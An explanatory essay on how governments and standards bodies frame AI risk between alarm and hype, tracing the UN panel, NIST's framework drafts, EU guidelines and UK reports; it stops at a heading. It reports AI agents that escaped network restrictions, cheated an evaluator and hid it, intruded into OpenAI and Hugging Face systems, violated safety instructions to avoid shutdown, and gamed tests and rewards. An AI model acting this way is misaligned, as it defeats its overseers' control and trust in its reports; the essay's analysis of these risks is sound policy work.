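# How Public Institutions Position Themselves Between AI Doom and AI Hype

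## What a balanced position on AI is, and how a framework lets a risk in or keeps it out

Over the past decade, governments, standards bodies and international organizations have published principles, risk guidance, expert assessments and laws on artificial intelligence (AI). These institutions often present their position as a balance between predictions of catastrophe and promises of abundance. Two statements from 2026 are typical. At a summit in New Delhi on 20 February, the United Nations Secretary-General, António Guterres, called for "Less hype, less fear. More facts and evidence", as quoted in Hürriyet Daily News' *UN panel aims for 'human control' of AI*. Britain's AI minister wanted the government to find a middle ground between "boomerism" and "doomerism" but complained only about doomerism, as the headline of PoliticsHome's *There Is Too Much Westminster 'Doomerism' About Artificial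 Intelligence, Says AI Minister* (2026) suggests.

In this debate, doom is the view that advanced AI may well cause human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. The label often comes from critics. Jacob Coxon, a former employee of the AI developer Anthropic, put the view starkly in September 2026, saying that AI developers believed the technology "could kill us all by the end of ...". Hürriyet Daily News repeated the remark in *UN AI experts warn against 'apocalyptic' rhetoric on risks*. Hype means claims about AI's abilities or benefits that go beyond the evidence. One example is the investor Marc Andreessen's belief that more technology can solve every material problem, which *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) quotes from Andreessen's manifesto. Balanced framing presents an official position as the reasonable middle between alarm about AI and enthusiasm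 for it.

Hype is overstatement by definition, but doom is a prediction that may be well or poorly supported. Anyone who presents the two as opposite excesses has judged that prediction to be excessive without arguing against it.

### Three meanings of "balanced"

The British minister's version of balance means finding two camps of opinion and standing between them. That position depends on who else is speaking. If the enthusiasts make more extravagant claims, the midpoint shifts towards them, even though nobody has learned anything new about AI. It also assumes that there are only two camps. Oldenburg and Papyshev describe three, based on a small sample of one manifesto-like text from each. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute warn that a superintelligent system with the wrong goals would wipe out humanity. Andreessen treats regulation as a threat to progress. The Distributed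 AI Research Institute belongs to a camp of critics concerned with harms already under way, such as surveillance, exploited labour and racial bias, and its members want communities to be free to refuse harmful systems. A midpoint between predictions of extinction and abundance does not obviously help decide whether a police force should use a biased system today.

A middle position can also be a theory in its own right. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor contrast their view with both utopian and dystopian visions of AI. They argue that both visions treat AI as something like a separate species, highly autonomous and potentially superintelligent, whereas they class it with electricity and the internet. This is a substantive claim about what AI is and will become. It may be right, but the fact that it falls between two other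 views is not evidence for it.

Balance can instead mean weighing benefits against harms. When a UN panel of scientists released its first report in July 2026, Guterres praised it for being honest about AI's "extraordinary promise" and clear about the harm (United Nations, 2026). Some ministers argue that there is little trade-off. Andrew Charlton, a minister in the Australian government, said that safety enables the AI opportunity because people use what they trust.

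Weighing AI's benefits against its harms requires a size for each, and the size of an uncertain harm is usually its probability multiplied by its magnitude. A hospital can measure how many more cancers its radiologists find with AI, but nobody has a comparable figure for a permanent loss of human control. Leaving that harm out of the sum because it has no number treats it as zero, which is a much stronger claim than the evidence allows. The total also doesn't show who gains and who loses. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, pointed out in a United Nations press release that the benefits go to places that already have institutions, skills and data, while elsewhere the same technology can displace workers.

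Balance can also mean asserting no more than the evidence supports, in either direction, as Guterres's phrase "More facts and evidence" suggests. Policy "cannot be built on guesswork", he said the same day, according to UN News' *Science-led governance of AI can help power sustainable development* (2026). Parallel Parliament's *AI Systems* (2026) records the British government making a similar case in a parliamentary debate in January 2026, when it said that without a shared scientific understanding it risked "underreacting to threats or overcorrecting against innovation". This kind of balance need not lead to a middle position, because if the evidence for a coming catastrophe were strong, an accurate report would be alarming.

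The opening of the July report uses all three meanings of "balanced" within a few lines. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) first promises to weigh, offering "a balanced analysis of the risks and opportunities" of AI. Its next sentence explains "balanced" as a commitment to evaluating empirical data, which is the evidence meaning, and adds "without undue bias towards optimism or pessimism", which places the panel between two attitudes. The panel then returns to weighing, with enormous potential benefits on one side and considerable risks on the other. Read strictly, "undue" permits any pessimism that the data justify, and the panel expresses some in the same summary when it warns that the gap between AI's capabilities and methods of managing risk "may lead to catastrophic outcomes".

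Another drafter could start from the same two sentences, cut a well-supported finding because it sounded pessimistic, and just as easily call the result "balanced". Something similar can happen in news coverage. Panel members spoke in New York on 21 September 2026, the day they published a brief about AI agents that had escaped their restrictions. Maria Ressa, the journalist who co-chairs the panel, objected to a debate in which the risk is either existential or "doesn't really matter". The other co-chair, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, asked people to separate what scientists know from what they can plausibly extrapolate, and to discuss the severity of the risks openly. Hürriyet Daily News ran the story under a headline about "apocalyptic" rhetoric.

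### The institutions and whom they can bind

Most institutions that write these documents cannot compel companies to act on AI. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the US Department of Commerce, develops measurement methods and technical guidance. Its *AI Risk Management Framework* is a risk framework, a document that describes how organizations can find, rate and treat risks. NIST intends it for voluntary use, calls it a consensus resource, and is now revising it.

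The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) are non-governmental bodies in Geneva that work through national members. Companies adopt their joint standards voluntarily unless a law or contract requires it. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a Paris-based group of mostly wealthy democracies, issued AI principles in 2019 as a recommendation, which carries political weight but is not legally binding.

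The United Nations General Assembly created the scientific panel in August 2025. The panel's 40 experts serve in a personal capacity. UN News (2026) describes their role as "scientific rather than regulatory", and governments may use or ignore their reports.

The European Union (EU) is the exception. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments, pass regulations that bind companies directly, including foreign companies that sell in the EU. The European Commission proposes these laws and enforces part of the AI Act.

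### Agents, misuse, misalignment and loss of control

An AI agent uses tools to take many steps toward a goal, whereas a chatbot answers and then waits. The model selects an action, such as running a program or opening a web page, and the software around it carries out the action and returns the result. This repeats until the agent reaches the goal or somebody stops it. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading systems could complete doubled every four to seven months.

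Misuse is harm done by people who use an AI system for bad ends. A fraudster may have it write convincing letters, or a novice may get its help with a cyberattack. The system can be working perfectly, in that it does what its user asks.

An AI system is misaligned when it pursues something other than what its developers or users intended. It doesn't have to be malicious or conscious. Developers train many models by scoring their attempts at a task and reinforcing whatever scores well. A model can learn to earn the score without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. It can also learn to interfere with the scoring, which is called reward tampering.

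Loss of control is when people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. In the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), Bengio named three conditions that could lead to it: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it, and an environment that allows it. A system with a misaligned goal mostly fails if it is incompetent, and even a competent one can do little from an isolated computer.

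Bengio said all three conditions came together in the summer of 2026. *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, outlines what happened. Between May and July, agents in cybersecurity training and tests at OpenAI got around network restrictions and communicated between runs that were supposed to be separate. They cheated an evaluator, tried to hide it, and broke into parts of OpenAI's systems and those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. No human directed the individual steps. People halted the activity, so this was a long way from a permanent loss of control. The panel gave no probability or date for a severe loss of control, but it declined to treat that uncertainty as evidence that AI systems will stay controllable.

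### Five questions about a framework

A risk can disappear from an official document without anyone having argued that it is unreal. The drafters' earlier choices may have left no place for it. Five questions bring those choices out:

1. How does the document define risk?
2. Which systems, uses and organizations fall within its scope?
3. How much evidence, and of what kind, does a risk need before the drafters include it? This is the evidence threshold.
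4. Who decides how much risk is acceptable?
5. Which categories of risk does the document list?

A common definition of risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity. Under the formula R = p × s, a one-in-a-thousand chance of a million deaths equals a thousand certain deaths. The formula can therefore cover rare disasters if someone can estimate p. Experts disagree about p for loss of control, so the result depends largely on whose estimate is used. ISO's general guidance on risk management instead defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives. This definition does not require a probability at the outset, but someone must decide whose objectives count. A company that applies it narrowly will count harm to strangers as a risk only if avoiding such harm is one of its objectives.

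The subjects a framework covers are usually easy to see. The UN panel's mandate covers the non-military domain, so its reports exclude AI weapons however much evidence there is about them. The stage in a system's life at which a framework begins to apply is less obvious. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* attributes the intrusion primarily to a research model that the company used only internally. Rules that start when a product reaches the market would not have covered that model.

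The evidence threshold matters most for harms that have not happened yet. Drafters may ask for real incidents, settle for laboratory results, or accept reasoned extrapolation. Those who insist on real incidents exclude every unprecedented harm. In July the UN panel accepted laboratory evidence, reporting experiments in which AI systems violated their safety instructions to avoid a shutdown. It also described an "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers need evidence to decide well but may be too late to act by the time they have it. NIST, for example, spent 18 months developing its framework. At the doubling rate the panel cites, the tasks agents can complete could become roughly six to 23 times as long over such a period.

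Waiting for better tests may help less than hoped. The panel found that leading systems are getting better at recognizing when they are being tested and at producing misleading results that favour their continued operation. A clean result is then weaker evidence of safety than it appears, but a framework that requires strong evidence of a risk before including it will still leave the risk out.

Risk tolerance is how much risk an organization or society is willing to bear to reach its aims. NIST lets each user of its framework decide this level. A profile, which applies the framework to one technology or setting, depends on the user's requirements, risk tolerance and resources. This is sensible enough when a bank chooses software for its own back office. It is harder to defend when the harm falls on outsiders, as it did with Hugging Face, which had no say in how much risk OpenAI accepted in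 its tests. A legislature can set one limit for everyone, although companies and regulators will still argue about whether a given system exceeds it.

A framework's list of categories affects which risks people notice, because people who work through a checklist mostly look for what is on it. If the list has no category for misalignment, they put a misalignment incident under the nearest one. OpenAI first understood the Hugging Face intrusion primarily as a security issue, and only later as the work of models that had resorted to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks. The category affects the fix, since engineers can respond to a security failure by tightening the network, while misalignment gives them reason to change how they train the models as well. The UN panel included both interpretations, treating neglected cybersecurity as the immediate lesson and training methods that can lead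 agents to adopt their own goals as the more serious concern.

A legally binding framework can still have gaps in the risks it covers. In *Systemic Risks Associated with Agentic AI*, Bellogín, Giudici and colleagues (2025) judged that the EU's AI Act only partially addresses the risks they describe, including agents that interact with one another and operate beyond meaningful human control.

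## Long-term risks are acknowledged and set aside, 2016 to 2021

On 12 October 2016 the White House and a committee of British MPs each released a report on AI. Both reports dealt mainly with technology already in use or close to it, but the two bodies also had to decide how to treat the more remote worry that machines might one day become more capable than people and escape human control. Over the next five years, most official bodies that took up this worry mentioned it, called it distant or speculative, and set it aside.

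### The American report

The National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates science policy across US federal agencies, published *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* in 2016. About a page of the report concerns "General AI", which the council defined as a future system at least as capable as a person across the full range of cognitive tasks. The report describes how such a system might build a more intelligent successor, which would build another, until machines far surpassed people. In the most pessimistic version of this scenario, humans would be "no longer in control of their destiny at best and extinct at worst".

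The council nevertheless concluded that such concerns "should have little impact on current policy", partly because it agreed with what it called the consensus of private-sector experts that general AI was at least decades away. In the covering letter, two senior White House officials called human-level machines "very unlikely" within 20 years.

The council's own evidence was less firm than its forecast. It cited a survey of AI researchers in which half the respondents put the chance of human-level AI by 2040 at 50 percent or more. That date was 24 years away, which is barely consistent with "at least decades." "Very unlikely" by 2036 is harder to defend, because a researcher who gives even odds by 2040 is unlikely to put the chance four years earlier close to zero. The council also noted that technology forecasts reaching more than ten years ahead, as its own 20-year forecast did, have rarely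 been more accurate than a coin flip.

The rest of the council's case doesn't depend on when general AI will arrive. The council argued that the government should adopt "almost exactly the same policies" in the near to medium term whether or not the fears were justified. It recommended addressing today's security, privacy and safety problems while funding research on longer-term capabilities and how to manage them.

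Work on present problems probably does help with long-term risks in many cases, since secure computers and better testing protect against both ordinary and extraordinary failures. But some long-term risks would justify measures that present problems don't. A government that expected AI systems to resist correction would want research on keeping them correctable, and perhaps some say over what developers build before they sell anything, while one concerned with privacy and self-driving cars would have little reason to pursue either.

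In case it was wrong, the council asked officials to watch for milestones on the way to general AI, and asked industry to warn the government when one was near. Researchers had suggested as milestones a robot that could do all routine housecleaning, a single method that replaced several specialized ones, and "transfer learning", where a system trained on one task applies what it has learned to others. In the council's example, a model trained to translate English into Spanish might go on to write poetry in Russian. But the only action the council attached to these milestones was a report to senior officials.

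Its wording also favored the more positive view. It linked the "dystopian vision" to science fiction and "some influential industry leaders", and credited "a more positive view" to many researchers, who foresaw helpful systems designed to operate safely. But people worried about general AI also wanted such systems, and doubted that anyone knew how to build them. The White House had heard directly from some of these people, as MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016) recounts.

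### Two British committees

The British MPs had also heard the argument for taking long-term risk seriously. The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2016) lists a joint submission from four groups, including the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge. When the committee published *Robotics and artificial intelligence* (2016), its acting chair, Tania Mathias, said AI had some way to go before it resembled the robots of *Star Wars*. She thought it "too soon to set down sector-wide regulations" but wanted scrutiny of the ethical, legal and social consequences to begin at once, according to Business Insider's *The UK is totally unprepared for our robot future, MPs warn*.

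*Back to the future* (2016), by the law firm HSF Kramer, reported that the committee proposed a standing Commission on Artificial Intelligence to develop governing principles. This was a better way to handle uncertainty than a 20-year forecast, because a permanent body can revise its principles as the evidence changes.

Eighteen months later, the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence was more dismissive. In *AI in the UK* (2018), it judged many hopes and fears about AI to be "out of kilter with reality" and the real opportunities and risks "far more mundane", though still pressing. One committee member, writing in the Society for Computers and Law's *AI*, presented Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking as pessimists and a former Microsoft executive as the optimist who thinks the market will solve everything. Almost any sober report would fall between those two positions.

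The Entrepreneurs Network's *Artificial Intelligence?* responded to the peers by citing wrong predictions by earlier peers. Lord Kelvin ruled out heavier-than-air flight eight years before the Wright brothers flew, and Lord Rutherford dismissed atomic power as "moonshine" in 1933. The American council had cited the opposite error. The AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted in 1957 that computers would beat people at chess within a decade, but it took 40 years. Anyone can pick a failed forecast that suits their case, but together these examples show that experts err in both directions, which is a reason to prepare for more than one outcome.

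The peers did propose one fairly strong principle, that AI should never have the "autonomous power to hurt, destroy or deceive people", as quoted in Rutland's *UK can 'lead way on ethical AI'*. This works well against a minister or company tempted to give a machine such power, but less well against a system that learns to deceive because deception scores well in training, since nobody decided to give it that power.

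### How the European guidelines changed between draft and final text

The European Commission set up a group of 52 experts in June 2018 and asked them for ethics guidelines. The group published a draft that December and a final text in April 2019. The final text gave less space to long-term risk than the draft did.

The *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018), from the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence, included a subsection on "potential longer-term concerns" that opened with a notice that members had not agreed about it. The group wrote that the scenarios might be very unlikely, but the harm could be very high, so people should keep them in view and spend resources on reducing the uncertainty. Its examples were conscious AI, AI that acts on its own moral judgements, and general AI that improves itself without supervision. The group added in a footnote that a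 self-improving system might lose its alignment with human values, even if its designers had built those values in carefully, because nothing would guarantee that its goals survived each redesign.

The final text still had a short passage on longer-term concerns, in which the experts mentioned "black swans" (rare events with large effects) and asked for regular assessments. The call to invest resources and the explanation of how a self-improving system could lose alignment were gone. General AI now appeared only in a footnote, as something that some people considered a long-term concern and many others thought unrealistic. Klöver and Fanta overstated the cut in *No red lines* when they wrote that the section had "disappeared completely", though the final version presented the risk as controversial without explaining what it was.

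Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz and a member of the group, had expected this. In slides for the European Parliament in March 2019, Metzinger (2019) listed general AI and artificial consciousness among the "unsolved issues" and called the guidelines short-sighted. He was harsher after publication. In an article excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, he wrote that the guidelines "ignore long-term risks" and "pretend to know things that nobody really knows", though he also called them a compromise that was still the best in the world on the subject. Haggstrom (2019) shared his disappointment in *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*. He and Metzinger had worked together on late additions, none of which reached the final text.

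Metzinger mainly blamed industry. Of the group's 52 members, 23 came from companies and only four were philosophers, and Metzinger accused the companies of "ethics-washing": prolonging an ethical debate to delay or replace regulation. His accusation is supported by a dispute over the list he and a colleague were assigned to write of things nobody in Europe should do with AI. Industry members pressed the group to stop calling these "red lines". But Klöver and Fanta reported that the ethicist Virginia Dignum and the philosopher Luciano Floridi had threatened to leave the group if the long-term passage stayed. If so, industry's influence doesn't fully explain the cut, and a group with fewer company members might also have removed the passage.

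Smuha (2019), the group's coordinator at the Commission, came closest to replying. Writing in her own name in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, she described general AI and artificial moral agents as the "most blatant example" of a topic on which nobody could reconcile the differing views. The public consultation had drawn more than 500 comments, and the commenters were as divided as the members. Some found the draft's tone too negative and others too optimistic.

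On this account, the footnote was an honest record of disagreement. But requiring agreement sets a high evidence threshold for a risk that is uncertain by nature. If half a group thinks a catastrophe is possible and half thinks it unrealistic, they have reason to investigate, but they will struggle to agree on a paragraph. The draft's opening summary had a related problem. The experts took it as given that "on the whole, AI's benefits outweigh its risks", but twelve pages into the main text they wrote that nobody can compute the probability of a black swan, so they could not have included such events in that comparison.

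Commercial hopes may have made the group less willing to dwell on catastrophe. The draft presents ethics as a way to develop "a unique brand of AI" for Europe. In an interview with Forschung & Lehre (2021), Metzinger still thought the basic European idea was exactly right. He also explained its appeal in commercial terms, saying that trustworthiness might become Europe's selling point if buyers could not trust American and Chinese technology.

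The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) does address control, listing human oversight and a fallback plan among its requirements. A developer who conscientiously applied these requirements to an agent would at least have to ask who could stop the agent.

### The OECD's definition and the Dutch call to demystify

The OECD's AI Principles, which 42 countries endorsed in May 2019, say nothing specific about general AI. They ask that systems be robust, secure and safe throughout their lifecycle, in normal use, foreseeable misuse and other adverse conditions. This is broad enough to cover accidents and criminal misuse. Misalignment fits less easily, because the 2019 text defines an AI system as one that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for "human-defined objectives".

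The phrase "human-defined objectives" in the OECD's definition of an AI system covers only what designers intend. A generous reader could still count misalignment as a failure to function properly, but the definition gives no reason to look for it. The OECD dropped "human-defined" when it revised the definition in 2023.

In November 2021 the Netherlands Scientific Council for Government Policy (WRR), an independent adviser to the Dutch government, published *Mission AI*. The council classed AI as a "system technology" like the steam engine, electricity and the computer, which takes decades to work its way through a society. It gave government five tasks, starting with demystification. The council believed that exaggerated hopes and fears both distract people from the questions they ought to ask about AI.

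The Netherlands had good reason to concentrate on the ordinary risks of AI. In January 2021 the Dutch cabinet had resigned because tax officials, relying partly on a risk-scoring algorithm, had wrongly pursued thousands of parents for fraud over childcare benefits. The case did not involve superintelligence, and public anxiety about it would not have helped those families.

Still, "demystify" is a loaded word for a disputed prediction. It implies that the fear comes from misunderstanding the technology, but some AI researchers shared that fear. The comparison with electricity, which Narayanan and Kapoor also drew four years later, also makes the fear seem misguided. A power station has no goals, so planners who study the history of electrification will find no case of a technology working against its operators. The comparison is more useful for thinking about infrastructure, skills and slow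 adoption.

### What the evidence supported at the time

In 2016 it was reasonable not to write laws for superintelligent machines. Nobody had built anything close to one, and legislators would have been guessing at what to regulate. Officials also had limited time, and biased decisions and unsafe vehicles were already hurting people.

The claim that long-term risks deserved little preparation was weaker. *Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a policy paper in the University of Cambridge's repository, accepts that human-level AI is a long way off but argues that the stakes rule out learning by trial and error. It recommends modest steps: more research, regular meetings between policymakers and developers, planning for several scenarios, and better forecasting. A government could have taken all these steps without believing that catastrophe was likely, and the American council had endorsed some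 of them.

Official writers also tied loss of control too closely to general AI, so when they judged general AI to be decades away, they treated loss of control as equally distant. Yet researchers had already seen small versions of the underlying problem in limited systems. In December 2016, OpenAI described a case of reward hacking in a boat-racing game. The program learned to circle a lagoon and hit the same targets repeatedly because this earned more points than finishing the race. It outscored human players even though it crashed and caught fire.

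This example undercuts a reassurance in the European experts' draft, that current AI still needs engineers "to precisely specify its targets". OpenAI's engineers had precisely specified a target, the score, but they wanted a boat that won races. The misaligned boat was harmless, and it would have been a stretch to predict from it the agents that broke into Hugging Face ten years later. But it showed that a system can pursue the wrong goal without human-level intelligence, which was a reason to watch for the problem in every generation of systems instead of waiting for general AI.

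The case for setting these risks aside also weakened over the period. In 2020 OpenAI released GPT-3, a language model that could translate, write verse and produce simple computer code when given a few examples in its instructions. It was clumsy and often wrong, but it did roughly what the American council had described under transfer learning, and it used one method for tasks that had previously needed several. By 2021 an official tracking the council's milestones would have had reason to move the forecast earlier.

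### The British exception

The British government came closest to doing so. In its National AI Strategy of September 2021, it said that it took the long-term risk of non-aligned artificial general intelligence seriously and that concern about AI safety was not confined to the fringes of the field.

The accompanying promises were administrative. The Office for AI, a small government unit, would coordinate work across departments to assess long-term risks, including a review of the government's technical expertise. Ministers would monitor AI progress more closely and work with the security services, the armed forces and leading researchers on how to prevent catastrophe. Ministers set no budget for this work, put no limit on what developers could build, and did not say what findings would lead them to act.

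In July 2022, ten months after the strategy, the same government set out its plans for regulating AI. It proposed that regulators focus on real, identifiable risks and leave low or hypothetical ones alone. Non-aligned general AI was still hypothetical, so regulators following that advice would have had no reason to work on it. The government did not create a well-funded body to study the dangers of the most capable models until 2023, after ChatGPT had made the subject hard to ignore.

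## How NIST wrote its AI Risk Management Framework, 2021 to January 2023

In the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, the US Congress directed NIST to write a voluntary framework for managing the risks of AI. On 29 July 2021, NIST issued a request for information asking the public what the framework should include. It published a short concept paper that December, full drafts in March and August 2022, and version 1.0 on 26 January 2023. It also held three workshops and published the written comments it received. Readers can therefore trace how a passage about catastrophic risk was added, removed and partly restored.

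### A passage on catastrophe enters and leaves the text

The passage began in the Future of Life Institute's *Response to the request for Information*. The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, told NIST in 2021 that effects are especially hard to evaluate when they are "long-term, low probability, systemic, and high impact". To assess them, it suggested adding up small effects, because a driverless car that fails only in rare conditions, or a recommendation algorithm that radicalizes one user in a thousand, can do a lot of damage once millions of people use it. It also suggested considering alignment, meaning whether powerful and increasingly general systems pursue what people intended, and argued that some failures of alignment could threaten human life as a whole.

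The institute also objected to NIST's statement in its request that some aspects of trustworthy AI would probably not be "sufficiently developed for inclusion" in the first version. This set a threshold for evidence, though a vague one. Researchers often identify a problem before anyone knows how likely it is or how to fix it, and drafters who wait for both answers will leave the problem out. The institute thought this would be negligent where the harm might be irreversible. It suggested that NIST could instead mention such a risk and say only that it needed more attention and research.

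Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute also asked NIST to use the common formula that risk equals probability times consequence, and to count consequences for society as well as for the organization that builds the system. Unlikely disasters would then rank high if they were bad enough. But Baum warned that many developers are poorly placed to estimate the probability or consequences of rare or novel events. They might do better to assess the factors that make an event more likely or more severe, although experts did not agree on how much each factor matters.

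NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework Concept Paper* (2021) repeats the Future of Life Institute's passage almost word for word. It uses these effects as the example of what makes AI risk unusual, and it recommends considering "the need to ensure the alignment of ever more powerful advanced AI systems". NIST's one notable change was to replace the institute's "catastrophic or even existential risks" with "costly outcomes or catastrophic risks", which removed the reference to human extinction.

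The Future of Life Institute's *FLI Response to NIST Concept Paper* (2022) thanked NIST for this "sensible inclusion", which was mostly in the institute's own words. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge also welcomed the passage, and its *Response to NIST AI Risk Management Framework Concept Paper* pointed out that leading AI companies and the British government shared the concern.

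Three months later, in the initial draft of March 2022, NIST left out the passage and did not explain why. In the closest remaining text, NIST wrote that some risks may have a low probability in the short term but "a high likelihood for adverse impacts", and that others may be latent now and grow as systems evolve.

Several groups asked NIST to put the passage back. In *Response to NIST AI RMF Initial Draft*, Barrett, Hendrycks and colleagues (2022), writing from the University of California, Berkeley, argued that models such as GPT-3 made the subject more pressing, because developers build many products on one model and a flaw in it could cause failures in several critical sectors at once. They also found NIST's remark about probabilities unclear, and it does seem to describe something as both unlikely and likely. They suggested saying that some unlikely events could do very great harm.

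NIST had presented the framework as a way of responding to new risks as they emerge, not as a list of every known risk. Barrett and colleagues agreed that adapting is often the right approach under uncertainty. But they considered it inadequate for events that people have already identified as potentially catastrophic and irreversible, because it would be too late to apply any lessons afterward.

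Schuett and Anderljung (2022), two researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, made the case from NIST's own publications in *Comments on the Initial Draft of the NIST AI Risk Management Framework*. They noted that NIST's 2012 guide to risk assessment already had a rating for a "catastrophic adverse effect", so NIST would not have had to adopt an alarming new word. The Future of Life Institute asked for the passage again, and also wanted NIST to say when an organization should stop developing a system.

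### What came back in August 2022

In the second draft, published in August, NIST reused the passage's four central descriptions but did not restore the passage itself. The concept paper had used "long-term, low probability, systemic, and high impact" to describe one kind of risk, as an example of the "unique challenges" of AI. NIST now paired each description with its opposite. It wrote that the effects of AI, like those of other technologies, can be near or distant in time, likely or unlikely, local or systemic, and large or small.

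Four pairs make 16 combinations, including an unlikely worldwide disaster decades away and a likely local nuisance next week. The whole purpose of the original was to give readers a reason to examine one combination more closely than others. The new sentence covers every combination but gives no such reason. NIST kept the same pairs in version 1.0.

In the other, stronger addition, NIST wrote that development and deployment "should cease in a safe manner" where harm is imminent or already severe, or where "catastrophic risks are present". In the same draft, it added "pro-innovation" to the list of qualities it wanted the framework to have.

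UC Berkeley's *Response to NIST AI RMF 2nd Draft and Initial Playbook* (2022) urged NIST to keep the sentence about stopping. NIST kept it, with some edits, in its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023). The August version called for a pause in "some cases" where a system presented "the highest risk", until the risks were sufficiently "mitigated". In January NIST made the sentence firmer by deleting "some", but loosened it by changing "the highest risk" to "unacceptable negative risk levels" and "mitigated" to "managed".

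Mitigating a risk means reducing it. In NIST's scheme, an organization can manage a risk by mitigating, transferring, avoiding or accepting it. A company could therefore argue that it had managed a catastrophic risk by buying insurance, or by having an executive formally accept it. The wording allows this reading, although NIST probably didn't intend it and the word "sufficiently" counts against it.

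### What happened to the other requests

The commenters asked for many other things. The drafts show which ideas NIST was willing to print, but a match between a request and the later wording does not prove that the request caused the change, because other people may have asked for the same thing.

| Request | Who made it | Result in version 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Define risk by probability and consequence, and count harm to society | Baum | Met |
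| Restore the concept paper's passage on catastrophic risk and alignment | Barrett and colleagues, Schuett and Anderljung, Future of Life Institute | Not met, apart from two words in the sentence on stopping |
| Say when development should stop | Future of Life Institute | Partly met, without a test |
| Add a guiding principle on alignment | Schuett and Anderljung | Not met |
| Give misuse its own place among the characteristics of AI | Schuett and Anderljung | Partly met: NIST mentions abuse and misuse under security |
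| Set up internal audits of how well the framework is working | Schuett and Anderljung | Partly met: NIST encourages periodic evaluation but names no audit function |
| State how often NIST will update the framework, for example every two years | Schuett and Anderljung | Partly met: a formal review by 2028 |
| Assess how general a system is, and whose interests it serves | Future of Life Institute | Not met as characteristics of trustworthy AI |
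| Measure and respond to all identified risks, not only the most significant | UC Berkeley | Partly met: measurement starts with the most significant, and planned responses cover high priorities |
| Test that a system is safe before deployment | UC Berkeley | Met |

NIST most readily accepted requests about procedure and clear wording, but it resisted requests to name a particular danger, at least when that danger was misalignment.

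In their September comments, the Berkeley group had offered a way to look for misalignment without forecasting. They drew on their paper *Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management* (2022), by Barrett, Hendrycks, Newman and Nonnecke. They described cases in which a system meets its literal goal but causes harm its designers did not foresee, and warned that the problem would matter more as systems grew in scale and ability. They proposed that NIST's Playbook, an online companion with suggested actions, tell users to ask which "unintended perverse or adverse behaviors" a system's objective might encourage.

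In 2016, OpenAI's engineers could have asked what their boat-racing program would do if it pursued only points. Asking this question requires no opinion about superintelligence or estimate of probability. NIST did not include it among the outcomes listed in the framework itself.

Comments from companies could be just as probing. A reviewer at Avanade, an IT consultancy, annotated both of NIST's drafts, often to ask for plainer language. The reviewer wanted the security passage to cover the integrity and availability of the AI system as well as its data, and version 1.0 does. The reviewer's most important objection was to NIST's advice to fold AI risks into a company's general risk management. Companies keep registers of the risks they face, and the reviewer warned that someone who enters AI risks in such a register will most likely assess the effects on the company and ignore the effects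 on people and society. This warning is hard to dismiss as activism, because Avanade's business is helping companies use technology. NIST kept the advice.

NIST gave civil liberties much more prominence than catastrophe. In the concept paper, the August draft and version 1.0, it used threats to civil liberties and rights as its example of a harm from AI. It called the finished framework "rights-preserving" and made privacy and fairness two of the seven headings for describing trustworthy AI.

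NIST may have left out alignment partly because ordinary companies had no methods for achieving it. Schuett and Anderljung conceded that human values would be difficult to put into practice, and thought organizations could more realistically align systems with the intentions of their users or operators. But vagueness alone can't explain the omission, because NIST included fairness even though it wrote that fairness can be "complex and difficult to define". By 2022 there was a long record of biased systems hurting people, and no comparable record for misalignment.

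The omissions could matter even though the framework is voluntary. The Foundation for American Innovation's *NIST's Artificial Intelligence Framework Should Address Low-Probability, High-Impact Risks* pointed out that insurers or courts might expect AI developers to show reasonable use of NIST's guidance as part of taking due care. A company could then ignore a danger missing from the guidance and still appear to have taken due care.

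### How an organization uses the framework

NIST's framework divides the work of managing AI risk into four functions (Govern, Map, Measure and Manage), which are split into 72 specific outcomes. An organization can choose which outcomes to pursue and work on most of them in any order, though NIST expects it to start with Govern.

Under Govern, the company decides who is accountable for the system, trains those people, and sets a policy on how much risk it will tolerate. Senior executives take responsibility for decisions about building and using the system. The company also plans how to retire the system safely. NIST wants a diverse team involved throughout. NIST's *AI RMF 1.0* web page notes that the White House told the agency in 2025 to remove this kind of language.

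The Map stage determines which risks the company lists. Staff describe what the system is for, where it will run, who will oversee it, and how it might affect people outside the company. They estimate how likely and how large each effect is, good or bad. They should then know enough to make an initial decision about whether to build the system.

Under Measure, the company picks tests for the risks on its list, starting with the most significant. It tests the system before deployment and regularly afterwards, and brings in either outside assessors or experts who did not build it. It also writes down which risks it will not or cannot measure.

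In the Manage function, the company decides whether to go ahead with the system, ranks the risks by impact, likelihood and the resources available, and plans a response to those it considers high priority. It also needs a way to switch off a system that behaves inconsistently with its intended use, and a procedure for recovering from a risk that nobody had identified.

A company using the framework repeats its steps because both the AI system and the conditions in which it is used change. The company can also write a profile that adapts the framework to its industry, as NIST later did for generative AI.

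### Where a catastrophic risk can enter

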